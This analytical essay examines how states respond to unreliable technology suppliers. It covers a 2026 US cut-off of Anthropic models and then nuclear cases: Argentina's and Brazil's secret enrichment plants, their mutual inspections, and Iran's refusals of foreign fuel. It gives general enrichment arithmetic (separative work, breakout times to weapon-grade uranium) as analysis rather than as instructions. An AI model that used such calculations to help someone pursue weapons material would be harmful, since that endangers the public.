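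There is much less evidence that allied pressure worked. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reported on 22 June that Britain and the EU were lobbying for exemptions and that Washington was not expected to grant Britain's. Four days later the first exemptions went to organisations in the United States. The controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards and offered the government closer cooperation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Allied complaints may have helped, but none of these events depended on them.

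Americans also lost access to the models, but only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. That loss gave American businesses a reason to want access restored. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If AI companies build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners. There would then be less domestic pressure to lift the order, and the cut-off could last longer.

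Supporters of the optimistic reading can point to the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. It had largely abandoned the restrictions by 2000, partly because of industry pressure and partly because encryption had spread through academic papers and free software. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) likewise argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. That is a good reason to expect similar abilities to appear elsewhere eventually, but it does not help a customer whose model stays on an American server.

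The June case is also a mild test. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much around it, although some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or a rival's. An order against every American frontier model, after a year of use in public services, would do far more damage, and it is hard to predict from the 18 days in June how long such an order would last.

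### How it differed from a nuclear fuel cut-off

The American nuclear fuel law of 1978 was also a change of terms by the supplier's government, but it gave customers much more time.

| | American AI models in 2026 | American nuclear fuel after 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A reported ninety-minute ultimatum to Anthropic, and none for customers | 18 to 24 months before the new condition applied |
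| Time until the service stops | Hours | Usually months, until the reactor needs new fuel |
| Stock the customer can hold | None through an API | Years of fuel, if the customer can pay for it |
| Replacement | An older or rival model, often the same day | Enriched uranium from another seller, but a new fuel design can take years |
| Recovery | 19 days for Fable 5 and longer for some users of Mythos 5 | More than four years of dispute over Tarapur before France agreed to take over |

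AI customers got less warning and had no stockpile, but they could find a substitute faster and their supplier resumed service sooner. Whether the disadvantages outweigh the advantages depends on the use. A reactor operator who refuels once a year might not notice a delivery 19 days late. A tax ministry that fell 8,000 returns behind each day would have had 152,000 waiting by the time Fable 5 returned, unless it had switched to another model.

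## How Brazil and Argentina built enrichment plants in secret

Some states respond to unreliable suppliers by building the technology themselves. From the late 1970s, Argentina and Brazil each secretly developed a way to enrich uranium and announced it only once it worked. Both later let inspectors into the plants and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and neither had to give up enrichment.

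### Argentina learns by buying in parts

Jorge Sábato, a metallurgist at Argentina's atomic energy commission, CNEA, thought a developing country should treat every purchase of foreign technology as a chance to learn. Foreign companies liked to sell a power station as a complete package, but Sábato wanted the buyer to study each part, work out which ones local firms could make, and import only the rest. *The rise of the Argentine Nuclear Program* (Rodríguez, 2023) describes the nuclear programme as part of a wider policy of encouraging local industry to replace imports.

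CNEA applied the idea to its first power station in the 1960s. Its own staff wrote the feasibility study, a job that most countries gave to foreign consultants. They also favoured reactors that run on natural uranium, which Argentina could mine, because most other designs needed enriched fuel and the United States dominated exports of it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina*, this policy made the Canadian and German bids the most attractive, and the German company KWU won by offering to finance the full cost. Its 362-megawatt reactor, Atucha, began producing power in 1974.

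Atucha needs heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons but absorbs few of them, which lets natural uranium sustain a chain reaction. Argentina had therefore replaced its need for imported fuel with a need for imported heavy water. But a reactor loses only a little of its heavy water each year, so a heavy water supplier has much less leverage than a fuel supplier once the reactor is running.

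### The plant at Pilcaniyeu

Argentina's research reactors still needed enriched uranium, and the United States stopped supplying it after Congress tightened the export rules in 1978. CNEA turned to INVAP, a technology company it had founded with the province of Río Negro in 1976. INVAP began building an enrichment plant in secret at Pilcaniyeu, in a thinly populated part of Patagonia.

The plant used gaseous diffusion, the method of the early American enrichment plants. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through a membrane full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move faster and pass through a little more often. The gain depends on the square root of the ratio of the two molecular weights, 352 and 349, so one membrane can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 0.43 percent at most. A plant needs hundreds of stages to make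 reactor fuel and uses roughly fifty times as much electricity as centrifuges would. But it does not need the precisely balanced, fast-spinning rotors that make centrifuges hard to build.

CNEA's head, Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, announced on 18 November 1983 that Argentina could enrich uranium, three weeks before the military government handed power to an elected president. General Reynaldo Bignone, the outgoing president, wrote to his Brazilian counterpart that Argentina had done it "without any external assistance", and called it a step towards Latin American self-sufficiency. American intelligence had missed the project. The CIA noted that Argentina had given no sign of seriously considering a diffusion plant, although it had long said that it wanted a complete fuel cycle.

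The announcement came well before the plant could produce much. In a 1985 assessment published by the Wilson Center, the CIA credited Argentina with "at least a proof of principle" and did not expect full operation before 1987 or 1988. World Nuclear News' *Argentina inaugurates enrichment plant* (2015) gives the original capacity as 20,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. By Holdren's figures, that is enough for about 2,700 kilograms of 5 percent fuel a year, or 14 percent of what one large reactor consumes. The same capacity could in principle enrich enough uranium for two simple gun-type bombs a year, although INVAP would have needed a much longer chain of membranes to enrich uranium that far.

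The Pilcaniyeu plant produced only on an experimental scale in the 1980s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. CNEA had planned to use uranium enriched to about 1 percent in its power reactors, which would have made each load of fuel last longer. Atucha switched to slightly enriched fuel in the 1990s, but the uranium was imported, so Pilcaniyeu contributed almost nothing to Argentina's electricity.

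Sources disagree about whether the Pilcaniyeu plant first closed in 1989 or 1996. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner reopened it in November 2015, and by 2018 the government had halted its operations again, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina halts operations of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment facility* (2018).

INVAP did much better than its enrichment plant and went on to export research reactors, including one that opened near Sydney in 2007. Its success is good evidence for Sábato's view that a country gains skills by making things itself, but a state could have gained most of those skills by building only reactors.

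### Brazil buys a method that nobody else used

Brazil's interest in enrichment began earlier. In the early 1950s Admiral Álvaro Alberto, head of the country's research council, negotiated the purchase of centrifuges from West Germany despite strong American opposition, according to the Wilson Center. The machines reached Brazil only in 1956 and never led to a plant.

In June 1975, a year after the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders, Brazil signed a much larger agreement with West Germany for up to eight power reactors, as well as plants for enrichment and reprocessing. West Germany could not freely offer centrifuges, because it had developed them with Britain and the Netherlands, and the Dutch objected. Instead, it offered the jet nozzle process, which shoots a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and hydrogen along a tightly curved wall. The heavier molecules crowd towards the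 wall, and a sharp edge splits the stream.

The jet nozzle worked in a laboratory, but no country had used it commercially, and it needed even more electricity than gaseous diffusion. Brazil eventually abandoned it. Of the eight reactors, only Angra 2 has produced power, starting in 2000, and work on Angra 3 has stalled. The complaint about lost learning applies to this deal, because Brazil paid heavily for a transfer of technology and received a method that its supplier did not use at home.

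The armed forces had already started working on alternatives. From 1979 they ran what Brazilians call the parallel programme, which used no equipment from the German agreement and so was not covered by its inspections. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the navy worked on centrifuges with IPEN, a nuclear research institute in São Paulo. The army chose graphite reactors suited to making plutonium, and the air force studied laser enrichment, but only the navy's project succeeded.

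The centrifuge team, led by naval engineer Othon Pinheiro da Silva, built its first machine in 1981 and had nine by 1984, according to NTI. President José Sarney made the work public in September 1987. By then, IPEN had reportedly produced several kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2 percent. A pilot plant followed in 1988 at the navy's Aramar centre in Iperó, São Paulo state. The armed forces paid for much of the programme through secret bank accounts, so its full cost is uncertain.

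### Whether either country wanted a bomb

The case that Argentina sought a bomb rests mainly on its capability. It had an uninspected enrichment plant and was building another plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. The CIA concluded in 1985 that Argentina was developing facilities that "could support a nuclear weapons development effort", but it had not changed its assessment of whether Argentina wanted weapons. No comparable evidence has emerged of an Argentine bomb design or test site. Hurtado de Mendoza (2009), a historian of science in Buenos Aires, argues that the usual frameworks for interpreting the nuclear aims of countries like Argentina are weak. This criticism is fair, because analysts who infer intent from capability will see a weapons motive in almost any enrichment plant.

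There is more reason to suspect part of Brazil's government. In 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* revealed that the air force had drilled a shaft about 320 metres deep at its base in Cachimbo, in the Amazon. The Carnegie Endowment says the air force reportedly worked on weapon design as well as a test site. A narrow shaft that deep on a remote military base is hard to explain except as preparation for an underground nuclear explosion.

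Brazil had no nuclear device to explode in it, however. The Carnegie Endowment reports that neither of the navy's enrichment plants is believed to have made weapon-grade uranium. Producing ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2 percent takes only about 5 SWU, while producing 25 kilograms at 93 percent for one bomb takes about 5,000. The navy wanted enriched uranium to fuel a submarine.

Both governments claimed the right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for digging canals or harbours. Brazil had already claimed this right in the NPT negotiations. An officer could therefore work on an explosive device without admitting to a weapons programme, and perhaps without deciding whether it was one. The evidence suggests that some Brazilian officers wanted the option of a bomb but that the state never committed to building one. In its report to the NPT's 2015 review conference, Brazil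 (2015) states that it has never developed nuclear weapons. This statement omits the shaft but is accurate if it refers to finished weapons.

### Presidents visit each other's plants

Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 under Raúl Alfonsín, and Brazil in 1985 under José Sarney. The two presidents used their countries' secret plants to build trust. In July 1987, Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu as part of a campaign for mutual inspections, which Brazil's government was resisting. Sarney later said the visit showed Brazil that the Argentines were ten years ahead (Fleck, *Argentina estava dez anos a frente na questao nuclear diz ex presidente*). He probably overstated Argentina's lead, since the Brazilian navy already had working centrifuges, a far more efficient technology than Argentina's. Two months after the visit, Sarney told Alfonsín about the centrifuges before he told the public.

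| Date | Step | Who could see the once-secret plants |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Alfonsín and Sarney declare their nuclear aims peaceful and set up a joint working group | Nobody from outside |
| July 1987 and April 1988 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu, and Alfonsín attends the opening of the Aramar plant | Invited guests |
| November 1990 | Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor agree on a joint system of nuclear accounting | Invited guests, with inspections planned |
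| July 1991 | A bilateral agreement bans all nuclear explosives and creates a joint inspectorate | The other country's inspectors, from 1992 |
| December 1991 | Both states, the inspectorate and the IAEA sign a four-party safeguards agreement | IAEA inspectors too, once it took effect in March 1994 |
| 1995 and 1998 | Argentina, then Brazil, joins the NPT | No change |

In September 1990, Collor threw a shovelful of lime into the Cachimbo shaft and renounced nuclear explosions. This prepared the way for the 1991 agreement, which banned even peaceful nuclear explosions on the grounds that nobody can tell a peaceful device from a bomb.

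Earlier agreements had let inspectors into both countries, but only to check what foreign suppliers had sold them. The IAEA Bulletin (1994) explains that these agreements did not cover material from the two autonomous programmes, which the bilateral agreement brought under inspection for the first time. Both states had objected to the NPT for decades as discriminatory, but by the time they joined, they had already accepted the inspections it requires, so joining required little more of them in practice.

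### How the neighbours inspect each other

The joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), is based in Rio de Janeiro. It sends inspectors from each country to sites in the other. Most inspectors work for nuclear organisations at home and join ABACC for particular missions, so those who inspect an enrichment plant may know from experience how one works. Biaggio, Marzo and colleagues describe how ABACC chooses inspectors whose background suits the facility.

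Each operator reports how much uranium entered the plant, how much left and how much remains. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records, then weigh cylinders, measure the enrichment of the uranium inside and take samples. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. If the amount of uranium-235 going in differs from the amount coming out as product and waste by more than measurement error, the difference must be explained.

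The IAEA also inspects, often on the same visit, and must be able to reach its own conclusions. If it found a breach, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council, according to NTI. Without this second check, two friendly governments could agree to overlook each other's violations. It also helped that ABACC started first. Brazil's Congress took two years to approve the four-party agreement, which gave ABACC time to start work on its own before working alongside the IAEA, according to a participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC*. ABACC (2026) records 1,000 inspections by 2000.

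Mutual inspection also partly answers the objection that being inspected gives a country lower standing. An Argentine who inspects Brazil's plant at Aramar may later host a Brazilian inspector at Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu. In most other countries without nuclear weapons, only an international body inspects, while the nuclear-armed states have no comparable duty.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

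Brazil went from laboratory to industrial centrifuge enrichment at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. In 2004, as the first machines there neared operation, it hid them behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Brazilian officials said the navy had developed an unusually efficient rotor, held up by magnets, and inspectors might leak the design. Some foreign experts suspected that Brazil was hiding a design it had copied from Europe.

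The two sides agreed late that year that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves. This is a reasonable arrangement for tracking nuclear material, because inspectors can do that by measuring everything that goes in and out and checking that nobody has rearranged the pipes. It leaves open where the centrifuge design came from, which might reveal whether Brazil has had help from abroad or has more centrifuges elsewhere.

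Resende opened officially in 2006. Its first ten groups of centrifuges, completed in 2022, can supply about 70 percent of the enrichment needed by Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two working reactors. Together the reactors generate about 2 percent of the country's electricity. More than forty years after the navy began its research, the plant can therefore enrich enough uranium for roughly half of one percent of Brazil's power supply. Brazil still has to buy enrichment abroad for most of its fuel.

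The inspections have become routine. In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazilian enrichment plants. Speakers from the navy's technology centre took part, and some of the course was held at Resende.

### Why Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol

Brazil still rejects the Additional Protocol and its wider inspections. The protocol would require Brazil to report where it makes centrifuge parts and to let inspectors visit. Brazil objects mainly on grounds of fairness. Brazil (2026) told this year's NPT review conference that such protocols are voluntary and that nobody may make them "a condition for the exercise of Treaty rights". In 2015 it also argued that any new duties for states that have given up nuclear weapons should take account of whether the nuclear-armed states disarm.

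Brazil also told the conference that the IAEA had consistently found no diversion of "declared nuclear material". The weakness in this position is that the finding covers only material Brazil has reported. Ordinary inspections are good at tracking such material, but both countries once hid whole plants, and the protocol exists mainly to help inspectors find them. Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2025) told the IAEA's board that the current standard is a full safeguards agreement together with the protocol. ABACC reduces the risk, since Argentine specialists are well placed to notice something odd in Brazil, but it gives them no general right to search for secret sites.

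### Fuel for a submarine

The dispute matters more now because Brazil's navy is still building its submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, which will carry conventional weapons and run on uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Neither the NPT nor the four-party agreement forbids such a submarine. Article 13 of that agreement allows "special procedures" while nuclear material is in use for propulsion, because the fuel sits inside a secret military reactor that may spend months at sea.

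Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls the provision for military propulsion in safeguards agreements a loophole because it could take enriched uranium out of inspectors' sight. He is more worried about Australia, which plans to buy submarines with weapon-grade fuel, than about Brazil. Brazil replies that special procedures are part of the safeguards system and can still show that nobody has diverted the fuel. Either view could prove right, because the protection depends on what the procedures contain and no state has yet agreed on any.

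The talks began after Brazil notified the IAEA in December 2021, according to the IAEA director general's report *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024). Brazil presented a proposal in May 2022, and the agency responded with its own concept that autumn. In September 2024, inspectors tested a way to check the design of the navy's land-based prototype reactor without revealing its secrets. Japan told the board that the talks had sped up by November 2025, but in May 2026 Brazil still described the procedures as under development.

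Any agreement will go to the IAEA's board, where other governments could press Brazil on the Additional Protocol. The Rio Times reports that diplomats in Vienna told Brazilian journalists approval would be difficult unless Brazil gave way on some of its historical positions. Generous terms for Brazil could also become a precedent for other countries. South Korea notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted talks about its own submarines, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

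The inspectors have time because the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years behind schedule. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, also reports that the navy wants another $194 million a year. The programme had already cost about $5.6 billion by 2021, adjusted for inflation. Brazil (2022) calls the project "fully indigenous and autonomous", but the French company Naval Group helps with it. Naval News' *Brazil's nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group* reports two contracts worth more than €526 million in 2025. France says it helps only with the non-nuclear parts.

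President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defended the spending at Aramar in August 2026, saying that Brazil needed the strength "to say 'no'" and wanted to sell enriched uranium to the world, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026). Resende produces too little for large exports any time soon, so for now the first reason better explains why Brazil keeps paying.

### How far refusal worked, and why inspection followed

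Suppliers' refusals delayed both countries. Brazil tried to buy centrifuges in the 1950s and built a working one only in 1981. But the refusals also gave both countries a reason to develop enrichment themselves. Argentina started its diffusion plant after losing American fuel, and Brazil's navy began developing centrifuges after the German agreement offered only the jet nozzle. Lack of money has been at least as great an obstacle. The Resende plant is still small and the submarine is still unfinished, decades after Brazil mastered the technology.

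Inspection succeeded where refusal had failed, partly because it let both countries keep what they had built. To close the plants, the two new civilian governments would have had to give up a national achievement and confront their armed forces at the same time. Accepting inspectors was easier to defend, particularly when the neighbour accepted them too.

Several conditions made this openness easier than it would be elsewhere. Argentina and Brazil were competitors, but they had not fought each other since the nineteenth century and had settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979. Neither had a nuclear-armed neighbour, although Argentina had lost a war with nuclear-armed Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Civilian presidents wanted to bring the military under control, and disclosing its secret projects helped them do so. Both countries were deep in debt in the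 1980s and needed foreign lenders and technology. Their programmes were at a similar stage, so neither risked much more than the other by opening its facilities.

The plants were also too small to frighten most other governments. The same terms would be much harder to get for a state that built a large plant, faced enemies who expected it to make a bomb, and had already broken its inspection agreement.

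## Why Iran has refused substitutes for its own enrichment

Iran built much larger enrichment plants than Brazil or Argentina. It hid nuclear work from inspectors while doing so, and the governments around it expected it to make a bomb. Other states have spent two decades offering it alternatives to enriching its own uranium. Iran does accept foreign fuel for its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, which has run on Russian fuel since it opened in 2011. But it has never agreed to give up enrichment permanently in exchange for fuel.

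### A tenth of a French plant

In 1975 the Shah's government bought an indirect 10 percent share in EURODIF, the enrichment consortium in France, with a right to the same share of its output. It also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers dropped most of the nuclear programme and stopped paying. They demanded the loan back and later asked for uranium too, but France replied that the supply contract no longer applied. In 1991 France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran remained a shareholder but never received fuel from the plant.

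Iranian officials often cite EURODIF as proof that a supplier can cut off even a part-owner, though Iran broke off the arrangement first, which weakens their case. But the United States also stopped fuelling a research reactor it had supplied to Tehran, and the German company building Bushehr left it unfinished, so Iranian planners had good reason in the 1980s to doubt Western suppliers. In 1987 Iran began buying centrifuge designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It then secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002.

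### Enrichment in Russia

In August 2005, Britain, France and Germany offered Iran assured fuel if it made a binding commitment not to produce its own. Iran rejected the offer within days. Russia then proposed a joint company that would enrich Iranian uranium in Russia after Iran had converted it to gas at Isfahan. Iran would help finance and manage the company but would have no access to the centrifuge technology, an arrangement much like that of the foreign partners in EURODIF.

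In February 2006 Iran announced a "basic" agreement with Russia, but it wanted to continue enrichment research itself. The United States would not accept even a small group of centrifuges in Iran, and the plan collapsed. That April, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade.

The five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany made a larger offer in June. They repeated the Russian plan and added help with new reactors and a reserve of up to five years' fuel for Iran. But Iran had to suspend enrichment before negotiations could begin, and it refused.

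When Russia delivered the first fuel to Bushehr in December 2007, President George W. Bush said Iran no longer needed to learn to enrich. Iran answered that Natanz would supply another power station, at Darkhovin, which it had not yet built.

### Uranium in exchange for research fuel

By 2009 the research reactor in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes, was running short of fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. The IAEA proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about three-quarters of its stock, abroad. Russia would enrich it further and France would make it into fuel, which would reach Iran about a year later.

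Iran agreed in principle in October, but the plan then met strong opposition at home, including from rivals of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Iran asked instead to exchange the uranium for finished fuel simultaneously and on Iranian soil. This would have removed most of the plan's value to the other side, which wanted the uranium out of Iran during the year it took to make the fuel. For Iran, that year was the main risk, because it would have given up its uranium and had only a promise of fuel in return.

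Brazil and Turkey tried to solve this problem with the Tehran Declaration of May 2010. Iran would store the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey but still own it, and Turkey would return it if the fuel did not arrive. But Iran's stock had grown, so 1,200 kilograms was now only about half of the total. Iran had also begun enriching to 20 percent in February and did not promise to stop. The United States and its partners rejected the declaration, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

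### What the 2015 deal conceded

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran agreed with six powers in July 2015, succeeded because it limited Iran's enrichment instead of replacing it. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 percent and keep at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. For ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, out of about 19,000 installed. Inspectors received daily access to the enrichment plants and could monitor centrifuge production. In return, the other parties lifted nuclear-related sanctions.

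Each of those centrifuges produced roughly 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, and together they produced about 4,550. By Holdren's figures, this would have met 3 percent of the needs of one large reactor. Starting from natural uranium, the same machines would have needed a little over a year to produce 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, enough for a bomb. The permitted stock would not have shortened that time much, since it contained only 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235.

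Iran therefore had a programme that was of little use for generating electricity and would be slow to produce a weapon. But it kept its plant, its engineers and the principle of enriching at home, which the United States had refused to accept in 2006. It also sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium in exchange.

### After the American withdrawal

President Trump left the deal in May 2018, calling it too generous to Iran, and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded the caps on stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019. It reached 20 percent in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. In later talks with the Biden administration, Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would withdraw again, which Biden had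 no power to give.

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 97 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Making 25 kilograms of weapon material from this stock would take only about 130 separative work units (SWU), which even the few centrifuges allowed under the 2015 nuclear deal could in principle provide in under two weeks.

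Neither power stations nor Iran's research reactor needs uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran said it wanted the material for medical isotopes, but isotope producers elsewhere have used only small quantities of highly enriched uranium, and most have switched to lower grades. No civilian need Iran has described would require anything close to its stock of 440 kilograms. Iran also described its higher enrichment, more believably, as a reversible response to sanctions and sabotage. The stock gave Iran something to trade, but it also brought the country much closer to a bomb.

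### A regional consortium, then air strikes

The United States and Iran began new talks in April 2025. In May, unnamed Iranian officials said Iran had suggested enriching uranium jointly with Arab states and American investors. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, denied that the two sides were discussing this. Press reports soon described an American version, in which Iran could enrich at a low level until a regional consortium took over. Iran insisted that the consortium's plant be in Iran, but the United States wanted enrichment there to end.

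The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal on 4 June. He argued that nuclear power stations were no use without enrichment, because Iran would have to ask the United States for fuel and accept its conditions. Both objections would also have applied to an enrichment plant in another country, however much of it Iran owned.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, not its 60 percent enrichment, which it had declared. Iran called the decision political and announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined. Their 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both governments said Iran was getting too close to a weapon, but Murphy notes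 that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. They have never seen the new plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the attacks began.

### War and the June memorandum

Talks resumed in February 2026, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. By 12 June, a preliminary agreement was close. That day, Iran's state news agency said that 60 days of further talks would follow the agreement, and that Iran would press for its right to enrich and to keep its enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. Israel said Trump had promised that Iran would lose that material.

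The two presidents signed the memorandum on 17 June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Three days earlier, a senior Iranian official had said that the dilution would take place inside Iran (Geo News' *Iran says draft US deal includes oil sanctions waiver* (2026)). On 22 June, Vice President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026).

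The truce broke down on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by November, but Iran was still restricting traffic through the strait and the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

### Another offer of fuel

In September, American officials publicly returned to the idea of supplying fuel. On 13 September, Зеркало.az's *США готовы поставлять Ирану ядерное топливо* (2026) quoted Energy Secretary Chris Wright as telling Bloomberg that Iran could get fuel from abroad if it gave up enrichment. Two weeks later, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said US negotiators had already offered to sell Iran uranium and that Iran had refused. In an Al Jazeera report republished as Grenada Chronicle's *Mike Waltz* (2026), he compared the proposed terms to those of the United Arab Emirates, which promised not to enrich.

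Neither official specified a quantity or a price, or offered any protection against a later American government stopping deliveries. The offer also came from a country that had bombed Iran in two successive years. The Emirates had no enrichment programme to give up and were not at war with their supplier, so their agreement was a poor model for persuading Iran.

The two sides then argued about how much Iran could enrich and what would happen to its stockpile. Vance told Reuters on 6 October that Iran must make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he was dropping the demand for zero enrichment or describing a preliminary step. Later that month an Iranian official dismissed a Qatari proposal as "not an offer" and ruled out any flexibility on nuclear policy,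 according to International Business Times' *Qatar Presented Iran a New Proposal to End the War* (2026). Yet on 5 November another official said Iran had sent Washington its own nuclear proposal, to be discussed once the United States had met seven demands (Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026)).

Iran was firmer on the stockpile. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, said in an interview released on 11 November that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) adds that he had told this to Russia, often mentioned as a destination for the material. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was a little more flexible. In Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026), published on 21 November, he called a deal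 feasible if the uranium stayed in Iran and Tehran could use it as it saw fit.

Dilution inside Iran could satisfy Araghchi's main condition and the minimum in the June memorandum. Mixing the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium with natural uranium would produce about 8.8 tonnes at 3.67 percent, a third of what a large reactor needs in a year. It would also increase the enrichment work remaining for a bomb about fourteenfold. But Iran could enrich the uranium again if it still had enough centrifuges, so the value of dilution depends on how much enrichment capacity Iran keeps.

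Inspectors would also have to find the uranium first. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected Isfahan plant (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The agency had also noticed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels where it believes Iran stores highly enriched uranium (the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). Iran called the agency's reporting one-sided. In September, when the IAEA complained of "continued noncompliance", Iranian officials said they still respected their treaty obligations but could not admit inspectors until the sites were safe from attack.

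That fear is understandable after two bombing campaigns. But Iran's safeguards agreement does not let it suspend inspections for this reason, and without inspections nobody outside Iran can check that the uranium is where it should be.

Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. Ravid (2026) reports in *Scoop* that, as of 4 December, the United States and Iran had no direct talks planned. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end the naval blockade before any meeting, while American officials refused to make concessions just to get one.

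### Three explanations for the refusals

Iran's refusals could come from distrust of suppliers, a wish to be able to build a bomb, or national pride. These motives can coexist, but each would lead Iran to behave differently.

| Explanation | What Iran should do | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of suppliers | Accept a substitute if it receives the goods before giving anything up | Asked for a simultaneous exchange in 2009; swapped uranium with Russia in 2015 | Did not take up the five-year fuel reserve in 2006; relies on Russia for Bushehr |
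| A weapons option | Enrich beyond civilian needs, hide sites and keep its stock | Built Natanz in secret; enriched to 60 percent | Accepted strict limits in 2015 and kept to them for a year after the United States left |
| National pride | Accept tight limits on enrichment, but never zero | Asked to keep a small research programme in 2006; accepted one of little practical use in 2015 | Gained no prestige from plants that it kept secret |

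Iran's refusal of most of the offers does not show which explanation is right, because the offers required it to stop enriching, and any of the three motives would have led it to refuse. Waltz's account of the rejected uranium sale is therefore weaker evidence than he implied. Iran's acceptance of the 2015 deal is also consistent with all three motives, because the deal protected Iran from a complete cut-off, preserved a national achievement and maintained the skills needed for a later bomb.

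Distrust convincingly explains Iran's conduct in 2009, when the two sides disagreed mainly about who would hand over material first. It explains the whole programme less convincingly. A government that mainly feared losing fuel would have prioritised making or storing fuel for Bushehr, its only power reactor. Iran put much more effort into enrichment, although it had few reactors that could use the product.

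The wish for a weapons option best explains the secrecy and the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It also fits the IAEA's 2015 conclusion that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and had continued some activities until 2009. But a state can want the option without having decided to build a bomb, and for years Iran had enough material for several bombs without making one, as far as anyone has shown. Bargaining can also explain part of the rise to 60 percent, since Iran increased its enrichment after losing sanctions relief and offered to reduce it in exchange for more relief.

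Pride helps to explain why Iran has defended even a small enrichment programme despite severe consequences. It is still doing so after air strikes destroyed or badly damaged its main plants, even though it would lose little or no reactor fuel by giving up enrichment. But Iran would not need hundreds of kilograms of nearly weapon-grade uranium for pride alone. Pride and distrust probably sustain its demand to enrich at home, while the weapons option, or the leverage it brings, probably explains how far Iran took enrichment after 2018.

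Offering Iran a large fuel reserve on its own soil would be a better test of its motives if the offer also let it keep a small, inspected enrichment programme in exchange for diluting its enriched uranium. A government that cared mainly about pride should accept. One that mainly distrusted suppliers might even give up the enrichment programme once the fuel had arrived. One that wanted a quick route to a bomb would resist diluting the uranium or try to hide some of it. The United States would also have to make some of its concessions hard to reverse. Otherwise, after 2018, Iran could refuse simply because it did not believe sanctions relief would last.

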